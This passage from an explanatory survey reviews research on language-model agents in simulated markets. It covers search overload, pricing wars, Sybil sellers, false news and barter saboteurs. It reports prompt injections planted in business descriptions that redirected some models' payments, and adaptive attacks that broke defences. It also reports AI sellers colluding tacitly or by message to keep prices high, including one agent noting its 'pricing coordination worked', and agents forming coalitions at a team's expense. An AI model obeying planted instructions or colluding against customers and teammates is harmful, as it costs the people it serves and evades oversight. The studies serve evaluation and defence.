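| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |

In the paper's more exact figures, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ranked first of the five models with three results but fourth with a hundred, so a tester who used only short lists would have picked the wrong model for a large market.

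Bansal and colleagues call this a paradox of choice, but the longer list added few good choices. They generated three businesses around each customer's order and made sure that no customer's order was contained in another's, so nearly all of the hundred results were businesses that could not fill the order. The experiment measures how well an assistant handles irrelevant results, and a market with fifty suitable restaurants might produce a different curve.

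The number of agents also stayed the same. The utility formula has no term for what other customers buy, so these losses do not come from crowding. A single assistant facing the same 300 businesses would probably show much of the effect. This scale problem is therefore different from the overloads in the capacity games.

### The advantage of replying quickly

The researchers suspect that longer lists do harm partly because assistants tend to accept the first proposal they receive. An assistant that writes to many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get its first offer from one of them. In a separate test with three competing businesses, assistants chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage over later proposals at 10 to 30 times, though the smallest was 4.5 times, when GPT-4.1 hired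 contractors (60% for the first proposal against 13.3% for the third).

These ratios are less exact than they look. The published shares for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are 93.3%, 0% and 6.7%, and the other models' shares for proposals are also multiples of one fifteenth. This suggests that each model made about 15 purchases, so Sonnet's 14-fold advantage would be 14 purchases against one. In a related test of list position, the three businesses were identical. If the proposal test used the same three, the bias towards the first offer was unfair to slower businesses but did not make customers worse off. It would make them worse off if a better offer arrived second.

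An assistant can ignore the order of a list and still accept the first reply it receives. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among the three list positions. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested list order on a larger scale by giving 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels, each in both orders. Five small open models picked the first hotel in 88% to 100% of cases regardless of its attributes, while the other 23 responded to them. Because *PriceBench* tested single agents that could see all the options, it does not show whether newer models have learned to wait for further proposals.

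### Fake awards and planted instructions

A business can also try to win orders with a dishonest description, and Bansal and colleagues tested five kinds against an honest one. Three used ordinary sales psychology: invented awards, invented reviews and warnings of food poisoning at competitors. The other two were prompt injections, text that imitates a system instruction. The milder one told assistants to always choose this business. The stronger one announced an emergency and claimed competitors were under investigation.

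Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all but the stronger prompt injection, which partly worked in the restaurant market. Prompt injections often redirected every payment from GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b to the dishonest business, and the last two models also paid more to businesses with fake awards or reviews. The paper lists GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, but a chart caption in Microsoft's summary calls it far more vulnerable than Gemini.

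The texts were fixed in advance and the same for every model, so resisting them is weaker evidence than resisting an opponent that rewrites its text after each failure.

### Consumer welfare and total welfare

Consumer welfare excludes what businesses earn. If a customer pays $13 instead of $9 for the same meal, consumer welfare falls by $4, but the restaurant earns $4 more and total welfare does not change. Trivedi and colleagues counted the seller's revenue as part of welfare in their prompt auction, so the percentages from the two studies are not comparable.

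The choice between consumer welfare and total welfare as a measure matters most when customers buy from unsuitable businesses. Suppose 100 customers each value their order at $22 and pay $11. If they all buy from suitable businesses, they gain $1,100 in total and the businesses take in $1,100. If 33 of them instead buy from unsuitable businesses and lose the $11 they each pay, consumer welfare falls to 67 × $11 − 33 × $11 = $374, a drop of 66%, which is about the size of Sonnet 4's. The businesses still take in $1,100, so total welfare, leaving aside their costs, falls from $2,200 to $1,474, or 33%.

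If customers instead bought nothing, both measures would fall by the same percentage. An operator who sees consumer welfare drop therefore has to check whether agents are buying the wrong things or not buying at all.

### Firms that undercut one another

Restaurants in Magentic Marketplace have fixed menus and prices, but sellers in *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) set prices every day. Its market called "The Crash" has five firms run by language models and 50 consumers run by a simple program. A firm pays 1 for each unit it buys and 2 a day in overhead. About 30 consumers arrive each day, and each one looks at a limited number of firms and buys from the cheapest of them. A firm whose cash falls below zero leaves the market permanently. Each run lasts 365 days, and the researchers ran every setting three times.

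When each customer compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt, but none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The Gemini and GPT firms undercut one another until they sold below cost. Once most competitors were gone, prices rose to about 3.5 times cost. The Sonnet firms' prices settled at 1.94 times cost.

Survival did not require much skill. If five firms share 30 customers equally, each sells six units a day and needs a margin of about 0.33 on each unit to cover its overhead. Five programs that always charged 1.50 would stay solvent as long as customers split evenly among them and they did not overstock. Two of the three models would compare badly with such a simple rule, but Karten and colleagues compared the models only with one another and with specially instructed versions of the same models.

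Firms given the special instruction, called "stabilising firms", were told never to sell below cost and not to follow competitors' price cuts. When each customer saw only one firm, having three stabilising firms among the five reduced the bankruptcy rate to 20% or less with every model. When customers compared three firms, three stabilising firms were not enough to do this with Gemini or GPT. GPT's bankruptcy rate was over 80%, compared with 67% without any stabilising firms, but the increase may be due to chance because there were only 15 firms per setting.

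When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even when every firm had the stabilising instruction. The rules of the market are a likely cause. If every customer sees every price, the cheapest firm gets all the orders until it runs out of stock, while the others pay overhead without making sales. The market also taxes cash holdings at 5%. If the tax applies daily, as the profit formula implies, a firm with the starting cash of 500 and no sales goes bankrupt after about 51 days, compared with 250 days without the tax. Firms can therefore fail without anyone selling below cost, so the bankruptcy rate alone does not measure how destructively the agents set prices.

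Besides starting price wars, pricing agents can go wrong by learning to keep prices high together. Such agents would do well on Karten and colleagues' main measure, since none of them would go bankrupt.

### One seller with many names

In the second market in Agent Bazaar, 12 sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. Zero to nine of the sellers are false identities that one dishonest seller uses to advertise poor cars as better ones, a tactic known as a Sybil attack. Buyers rate each purchase, and a seller's reputation is the share of positive ratings among its last ten. When a false identity's reputation drops below 0.3, the dishonest seller replaces it with a new identity that starts at 0.8.

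A buyer's gain is the car's true value minus the price. A car in mint condition is worth $50,000, so buying one for $45,000 gains $5,000. A poor car is worth $5,000, so paying $45,000 for one advertised as mint loses $40,000, which cancels the gains from eight good purchases.

When the dishonest seller used three false identities, it received less than 5% of revenue, whichever of the three models did the buying. With nine, it received 10% to 17%, although it controlled nine of the twelve sellers. The buyers were therefore fairly good at avoiding fraud, but they also tried to buy less often, with attempts falling from about ten per round to six. Part of this decline is due to the design, which fixes the total number of sellers at twelve, so adding six false identities cut the number of honest sellers from nine to three.

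Karten and colleagues also wrote an instruction to make buyers sceptical, which lists typical prices for each quality and warns of misleading descriptions. When the dishonest seller used six false identities, the instruction cut that seller's share of revenue by about 30% and brought buyers from a heavy loss to near break-even.

Training had a much larger effect in the price market than in the car market. The researchers trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on simulated episodes. In the price market, all firms without the stabilising instruction failed before the training, but 68% of them survived when they competed with the trained firms. In the car market, training raised the share of false listings the model detected from 88% to 92%.

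Karten and colleagues combine the results from both markets into an Economic Alignment Score. The trained model scored 0.79, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.38, but only the trained model had practised in the markets that produce the score. The score's welfare component is the market's survival rate, so it can be high even when customers pay too much.

### A town with twelve times as many tourists

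In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) placed 100 agents in a simulated copy of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents could work shifts, shop, talk and move around. Those who owned businesses could also pay wages and change prices, whereas a firm in Agent Bazaar has to set a price every day. Most runs covered 336 simulated hours (two weeks) and used the open model Qwen3.8-27B.

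The main comparison is between towns that received 0.5 tourists per hour and towns that received six, with eight or nine runs of each. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high with more tourists. The number of businesses that sold anything rose from 304 to 458, a factor of 1.50, and the average revenue of an active business rose by a factor of 3.07. Total wages rose by only 3%, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Workers received about 7 of every additional 1,000 rupees of revenue. Prices hardly moved either, and owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items.

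The twelvefold difference that Regmi and colleagues call a shock was a permanent difference between separate towns. In another set of runs, the number of tourists in town rose 14-fold for 60 hours, but the figure of 4.62 does not come from those runs.

In a second experiment, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees, and the other 80 in the same town served as the comparison. After 311 hours, 96.7% of the extra money was still in the recipients' accounts. They spent more than the other agents by about 4% of the grant, a difference that could again be due to chance. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, but those estimates usually cover several months, so the short period may explain part of the gap.

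The agents called the price-setting tool only about 18 times in a run with some 28,000 tool calls, and nothing in the town requires an owner to review prices or wages. The results are therefore weak evidence that language models hoard money and neglect their workers. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but they did not test this. If such a reminder restored the link between revenue and wages, the prompt would be the problem.

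One failure in the town may have come from the software. About 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because of a limit on simultaneous conversations, and attempts to leave a conversation failed slightly more often. The late messages in the shared orders of Paliskara and colleagues were a similar fault. But the agents in the town also kept sending invitations after a clear error message, thousands of times in a run.

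How much the agents' ranking by wealth changed also depended on the length of the run. After two weeks, the ranking was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.83 in four runs of 12 weeks and to 0.75 in a single run of 26 weeks. From a two-week test alone, researchers would have concluded that the ranking was fixed.

### False news in a market for shares

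Financial regulators worry about shocks that reach many agents at once. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond the same way to similar prompts (The Business Times, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026).

In Ross and colleagues' simulated share market, the share's true value changes abruptly in rounds 33 and 66 of 100. Some traders run on a language model and the rest trade at random. After every round, the price moves in proportion to the difference between buying and selling. With accurate information, prices followed the true value most closely when the models traded most aggressively. The average error was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 2.10 with the more cautious Claude Sonnet 4.6.

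Ross and colleagues then added eight comments per round with the false claim that the displayed true value was 25% to 30% too high, and instructions to trade on the lower figure. If the price is 100 and the displayed value is 120, an agent that follows the comments puts the value between about 92 and 96, so it sells when it should buy. In a market of only language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

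Any group of traders who believed these comments would have pushed the price down. The result shows that the models did not reject a false claim repeated by every source, but it does not show that similarity between the models amplified the error, because every agent received the same comments. To separate the effect of shared comments from that of similar models, a tester could give each agent different false comments, some implying too high a price and others too low. If the agents still erred in the same direction, similarity between the models would be the cause.

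In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank are building a simulated financial market where language models will manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. Agent Bazaar lacks this rule-based baseline, which lets researchers separate the effect of language models from the effect of the market's rules. A project poster lists amplification under stress among the topics, along with the causes of correlated behaviour and ways of influencing it. In June 2026 BIS described the project as ongoing. It had not announced the number of agents or rounds, the models or any results.

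Even if a simulated market stays calm, a market that includes people may not. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language-model traders do not reliably produce the large price bubbles seen in experiments with human traders. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared language models with Q-learners in a setting like a bank run, where investors who expect others to withdraw have a reason to withdraw first. They concluded that the type of AI is a "first-order determinant of financial stability".

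### Saboteurs in a barter market

Some researchers test which rules keep a market going when dishonest traders arrive. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 trade three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent can produce one good. Its payoff falls by 1 for each unit it produces and rises by 3 for each unit it consumes of the other two goods, so if two agents each produce and swap one unit, both gain 2. An agent can also cheat by taking the other's goods and delivering nothing.

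The saboteurs were simple programs that always cheated. The first 50 rounds had none, then four joined in round 51, four more in round 101 and another eight in round 151. Ng and Shen tested seven mechanisms and a baseline in which agents could only send messages. The table shows the average utility of an honest agent, added up over the rounds.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, 16 saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
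|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation: a neutral program completes the trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Rewiring: agents can change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance: a program fines and suspends offenders | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only (baseline) | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
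| Sanctions: agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation did best, 29% above the baseline. If both sides hand a trade to the mediator, neither can cheat. Even saboteurs run by a language model, with a prompt improved over six versions, reduced honest agents' utility under mediation by at most 13.3%. Ng and Shen's mediator is free and never fails, but a real escrow service would charge fees and sometimes make mistakes.

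The baseline market, which had messages but no formal rules, stayed productive, although Ng and Shen had expected its self-interested agents to end up exploiting one another. Its utility fell by only 11% between the first and last 50 rounds, even though nearly half of all agents were saboteurs by then. It also beat four of the seven mechanisms. Contracts did worse than the baseline, mainly because they discouraged trade. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with messages only, and they breached 21% of the contracts that came due.

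Most of the differences in the table existed before the shock. Sanctions were already 41% below the baseline when there were no saboteurs. Mediation gained a 41-point lead in the first 50 rounds. At that rate, it would have led by 164 points after the full run, compared with its actual final lead of 347. A tester who looked only at the totals would attribute mediation's whole lead to its resistance to saboteurs. Each figure also comes from a single run, so the order of neighbouring rows could change in a repeat.

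### What each market holds fixed

| Market | Agents | Length | Models | What the tester changes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic Marketplace | up to 100 customers, 300 businesses | one order per customer | nine, including GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 | search results, descriptions | calculated optimum and simple rules |
| Agent Bazaar, prices | 5 firms, 50 scripted consumers | 365 days | Gemini 3 Flash, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | prices each customer sees | firms with a stabilising instruction |
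| Agent Bazaar, cars | 12 sellers, 12 buyers | 50 rounds | the same three as buyers | number of false identities | buyers with a sceptical instruction |
| Town economy | 100 | 2 to 26 weeks | Qwen3.8-27B, gpt-oss-20b | tourists, cash grants | few tourists, agents without a grant |
| Barter market | 18, plus up to 16 saboteurs | 200 rounds | DeepSeek-V3 | number of saboteurs, rules | messages only |

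Magentic Marketplace is the only one of these markets with a calculated optimum, which is needed to work out realised efficiency. For the others, a tester can say which condition did better but not how far welfare fell short of the optimum.

Firms in Agent Bazaar kept changing prices until most of them were bankrupt, while owners in the town left almost every price alone. This may be partly because the simulations used different models, and partly because the firms had to set a price every day, while the owners had to think of changing prices themselves. A real shop agent may work either way, so a test should prompt the agent to set prices as often as the product does.

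In every study that compared models, the choice of model made a large difference. Under identical rules, bankruptcies ranged from 0% to 87% across models, and the loss from longer search results ranged from 4% to 65%. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen with gpt-oss-20b in the town, median wealth fell by 23%, whereas removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect in six pairs of runs. Kireyev found that, given the same set of choices, agents booked hotels at average prices ranging from $247 with GPT-5.4 to $393 with Phi-4 Mini. Newer models have since replaced the commercial models tested, so the figures for individual models are out of date.

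More information made results worse in both Magentic Marketplace and the price market, but for different reasons. In Magentic Marketplace, long lists of search results confused the assistants. In the price market, the scripted consumers made no mistakes, and their ability to find the lowest price ruined the firms. Better models could solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

We also can't learn much from these markets about competition between different models. All five firms in a price market normally ran on the same model, and so did all the traders in the barter market. Sonnet's firms avoided bankruptcy when they competed only with one another, but a single Gemini firm selling below cost might drag their prices down. Similarly, in the road network of Carissimo and colleagues, one learner with a different setting could benefit while making the other 99 worse off.

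## Tests for collusion

Many firms in Agent Bazaar ruined one another with price cuts, but other sellers may collude to keep prices high. Collusion is coordination among some agents that benefits them at the expense of others or of the joint goal. It can be an open agreement, or it can be tacit, where each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same.

### Prices between competition and monopoly

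Most pricing tests use a market that the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues used in 2020 to study pricing programs. Two sellers each offer one product that costs 1 to make, and both set a price in every round. The cheaper seller gets more customers but not all of them, because the products differ slightly, and some customers buy nothing. At prices p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

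and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. If both sellers think only of the current round, the Nash equilibrium price is 1.47, which serves as the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.92. The usual measure places the observed price between these two.

price index = (observed price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

If both sellers charge 1.80, the index is 0.33/0.45, or 0.73. The same calculation with profits gives about 0.9, because each seller earns 0.327 per round at a price of 1.80, compared with 0.223 under competition and 0.337 under monopoly. Profits change little near the monopoly price, so sellers can earn almost as much as a monopolist while charging noticeably less.

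The profits also show how sellers can keep prices high without an agreement. Suppose both charge 1.80 and one cuts its price to 1.61. It earns 0.364 in that round, 0.037 more than before the cut. If its rival responds by charging the competitive price from then on, the seller earns 0.104 less in every later round than it did before the cut. The cut is profitable overall only if the seller values the next round's money at less than about a quarter of this round's. Collusion should therefore be harder when sellers are impatient, or when they cannot see each other's prices and so cannot respond to a cut.

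### From Q-learners to language models

Calvano's sellers were Q-learners, simple trial-and-error programs like those in the routing games. They learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, and when one cut its price, the other punished it before both returned to the high price. Many researchers doubted that firms would use such programs, because they need long and costly training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced them with GPT-4, which needs no such training. The agents knew their costs and past results but not the demand formula, and their prompts did not mention collusion. In runs of 300 rounds, they reached prices above the competitive level with both prompts tested. One prompt repeated that agents should not undermine profitability, and its sellers earned close to monopoly profits. The other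 stated that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and led to lower prices. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the findings also hold with GPT-5.2.

After each round, the agents wrote plans for themselves, some of which warned against starting a price war. To see whether such plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the plans alone, because a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, so avoiding price wars may explain only part of the high prices.

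### One market, two interfaces

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Competition should then push prices almost down to cost. Most of the simple learning programs they tested did reach that level, but language models did so only with some interfaces.

With one interface, the model named a price every round after seeing the full price history, including its rival's prices. With the other, it received a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds and returned a probability for each possible price, and a program used those probabilities to draw the price. Customers kept 15% of the total gains from trade when both sellers used the full-history interface and 95% when both used the summary interface.

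The researchers returned to Calvano's market and changed one feature at a time to find out which difference mattered. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made no real difference. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. With all the changes together, the index fell to 0.13. Each version had only five runs, and their results varied widely, so these effect sizes are rough.

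Hiding rivals' prices does not always protect customers. In one run, a seller that saw the full history competed with one that saw only its own results. The second seller learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, priced just below its rival most of the time, and earned 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. Prices remained well above the competitive level.

### Sellers that differ

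In Fish and colleagues' main experiments, both sellers used the same model and instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether collusion survives when sellers differ. They ran a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in Calvano's market, ten times per condition and for up to 1,000 rounds. Two sellers told to value future profits reached an average price of 1.80, an index of 0.73. When one of them was told to value only the current round's profit, the price fell to 1.62, an index of about 0.3. When one seller could not see its rival's past prices, the price fell to 1.58. Prices also stayed low when a language model faced a Q-learner. Pairing the model with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter version barely changed the average price, which was 1.78.

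Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens as more sellers join. They put the price at 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These percentages all use a competitive price of 1.47, which is correct only for two sellers, because the competitive price falls as more sellers compete. The table instead uses a competitive price calculated from the demand formula for each number of sellers.

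| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Observed price | Above competitive price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 0.26 |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. Adding a fourth and fifth seller reduced collusion, but by less than the published percentages suggest. The five sellers never settled on a common price, but customers still paid at least 15% too much.

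*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested mixtures of models from different developers in the same market with four sellers. Each of eleven combinations ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The models were each developer's cheapest, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit index was 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.24 for DeepSeek's model and −0.15 for GPT-5 nano.

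Mixing models had no consistent effect. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in unmixed markets, a difference that could be due to chance. A market with two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, more than either model reached alone, while a market with one seller of each model reached 0.02. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the seven mixtures differed reliably from the average of its component models.

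In mixed markets, Gemini raised prices by always opening at 3.00, the highest average opening price, but DeepSeek and Claude earned more by charging slightly less. A regulator who looked for the most profitable seller could therefore miss the one that had raised prices.

### Sellers that can send messages

The sellers described so far could communicate only through their prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), sellers could also write to one another. Five sellers and five buyers, mostly running on GPT-4.1, traded lots of metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. When a buyer's bid was at least as high as a seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint between the two prices.

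In some sessions, the chief executive also sent sellers a message threatening to shut them down if they did not keep their margins healthy. In others, sellers learned that an overseer was reading their messages and that they could lose their licence for colluding. The trade counts in the table are estimates, calculated by dividing total profit by the average margin, and the maximum possible count is 150.

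| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Trades, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers that could message each other asked for higher prices but earned less in total, though the margins of error for profit overlap. They probably earned less because their higher prices led to fewer trades. Each trade creates $20 of value however the two sides split it, so every lost trade lowers efficiency. Realised efficiency was about 53% without messages and 29% with them. The lost trades hurt both buyers and sellers, and comparing prices alone would not show this harm.

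The overseer lowered prices only when its superiors put no pressure on it. But in the message, the chief executive also told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their trades. That gave even a seller acting alone a reason to hold out for a high price, so the jump to $96 is weak evidence of collusion.

Agrawal and colleagues also varied which models acted as sellers. The average trade price was $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and $89.37 with a mixture. The mixed group earned the most, but the margins of error again overlap.

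A post on the forum LessWrong, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes a shorter auction with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The agents could use a chat channel, and the prompt did not suggest coordinating. Many sellers used the chat to propose minimum prices or to take turns winning the best bid. OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and scored them for anti-competitive conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

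These figures measure what agents wrote. The post gives no competitive price and no comparison with runs without chat, so it does not show how much the messages raised prices. Some of the highest-scoring examples are agreements between one seller and one buyer on the price of their own trade. That can be ordinary bargaining, although some of these agents also discussed shutting out rivals.

Similar messages have appeared in Vending-Bench, a longer business simulation by Andon Labs. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

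### Where the disagreement comes from

The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest. Collusion does not require a communication channel, since sellers in several studies reached high prices without one. Lee's results for markets where every seller used the same model show that the choice of model matters a great deal. Mixing models does not reliably lower prices, but differences in patience or information lowered them in Keppo and colleagues' main experiment. This fits the theory, because an impatient seller gains more from undercutting, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot punish a cut. Collusion can therefore fairly be called "fragile" when sellers have different goals or data, but not when they merely use models from different companies.

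Prompts also affect collusion, though banning it in the prompt has had mixed results. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. But Lee cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while external enforcement did. That experiment also used GPT-5-mini, along with two other models, but its sellers chose quantities rather than prices, which could explain the different result.

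The length of a test matters mainly when it finds no collusion. The DeepSeek pairs took 195 rounds on average to meet Keppo and colleagues' test for convergence, which required prices to stay within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. Four sellers took 542 rounds, so a 200-round test would have ended before they settled. The auctions of 8 and 30 rounds are far too short to show whether silent sellers would have learned to collude. Lee's Claude sellers, however, settled within 15 rounds, and a 300-round pilot gave nearly the same results as 200 rounds.

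### High prices without coordination

When prices are above the competitive level, customers are paying too much, but the sellers may have set those prices by mistake. The four GPT-5 nano sellers in Lee's market charged 2.62 on average, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and earned less than they would have under competition. A cartel in their position would have cut its prices to earn more. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers, so the whole group's prices drifted. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, all sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00. They described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but they earned less than half the competitive profit.

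The same problem affects one of the tests of fragility. Two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged 2.31 in a market where a monopolist would charge 1.92. When one seller was impatient, the average price fell to 2.00, which Keppo and colleagues count as weaker collusion. But the profit index is only about 0.14 if both sellers charge 2.31 and about 0.96 if both charge 2.00, so judged by profits, the pair with an impatient seller was much closer to a successful cartel.

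Simple learning programs can also get stuck at high prices. In Bichler and colleagues' winner-takes-all market, two copies of a program called UCB ended up 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed, although each learned only from its own profits and did not use the other's prices. Some researchers similarly attribute the high prices of Q-learners to too little experimentation. A program that has rarely tried a lower price may never learn that undercutting is profitable.

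In other cases the benchmark is uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price of metal, which is the midpoint of a range from $80 to $100. At any price between those two, the five sellers want to sell five lots and the five buyers want to buy five, so every price in that range is competitive in the textbook sense. The midpoint is a reasonable reference, but a price of $96 does not prove that anyone restricted competition.

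A tester can get better evidence by making one seller cut its price. Colluding rivals should punish the cut and later return to the high price, while sellers that are merely stuck at a high price may not react at all. Price logs can also provide some clues without this intervention. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 sellers lowered their prices after a rival's cut and kept them lower for several rounds. In Lee's markets, by contrast, Claude and Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about a fifth of the time after round 30. Their prices seem to have stayed high more from inertia than from fear of punishment. Customers are worse off in both cases, but an operator needs to know the cause to choose a remedy.

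### Coalitions inside a team

Agents that are supposed to work together can also collude to benefit a few members at the team's expense. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with tasks whose best joint result is known. In one task, six agents each pick a software ticket. The team gains points for completed tickets, more for urgent ones, and loses points when agents are poorly suited to their tickets or two agents pick the same one.

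The overall regret is the best possible team score minus the actual score. A high value may only mean that the agents are bad at the task, so a separate measure, the coalition advantage, compares the coalition with everyone else. It is the average individual regret among outsiders minus the average among members. If outsiders could each have scored 4 more points and members only 1 more, the advantage is 3.

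To measure talk, another language model reads the agents' messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5. Comparing the two measures separates agents that plan to collude and do so from agents that only talk about it, a pattern Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". The comparison can also reveal agents that gain an advantage without sending any suspicious messages.

In the main experiment, two agents received a private channel but no instruction to collude. Across 19 models, the average rating for collusive talk rose by 0.51, a clear increase. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the margin of error ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel had no detectable effect on what agents did. The advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance.

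Even the increase in talk may be mostly harmless. A rating of 1 means very weak hints of collusion, and in one sample message an agent only suggests that the two avoid picking the same task. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of secrecy. A larger test of one model, GPT-4.1 mini, with 50 task instances did find a higher coalition advantage. The researchers chose this model because its advantage was high in the first test, so they treat the result as exploratory.

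Explicit instructions had a stronger effect. When the prompt told the two agents to maximise their combined score, the coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. In a simulated hospital, a coalition's success depended on its members. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of distributing supplies could usually benefit themselves while the hospital's overall regret stayed at its normal level, so an operator who tracked only the team's total score would have missed the collusion. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims before others acted on them both significantly reduced collusion.

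## Tests with adversarial agents

The colluding agents described so far were ordinary sellers and team members. Testers can also add an adversarial agent, one built or optimised to exploit or disrupt the others.

The simplest test uses a fixed list of attacks, such as the fake awards and planted instructions in Magentic Marketplace. A tester can repeat it exactly and use it to compare models, but the list contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Results from such lists tend to overstate how secure models are. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and all 12 failed.

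Testers can also place a faulty or lying participant in the group. It usually follows a script, like the saboteurs in Ng and Shen's barter market. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) classes agents as reliable, faulty or adversarial. A faulty agent may make the same wrong moves as an adversarial one, but it does not time them to do the most harm.

The most demanding test uses a search program to optimise an opponent against one particular target. This can uncover weaknesses that testers had not anticipated, but it takes more computation, and the result depends on how good the search is.

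### Searching for the most profitable opponent

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) used profit as the only guide for the attack. The attacking agent plays four economic games against a target agent. Each game lasts up to ten turns, and the agents can send messages as well as make offers.

- In the bargaining game, two agents divide 100 points. Each has a cost of 30 if they agree, and both get zero if they don't.
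- In the auction, both agents bid for an item that is worth 30 to each of them. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid.
- In the trade game, the opponent wants to rent a computer chip for a day. The rental is worth 80 to the opponent and costs the target 40 to provide.
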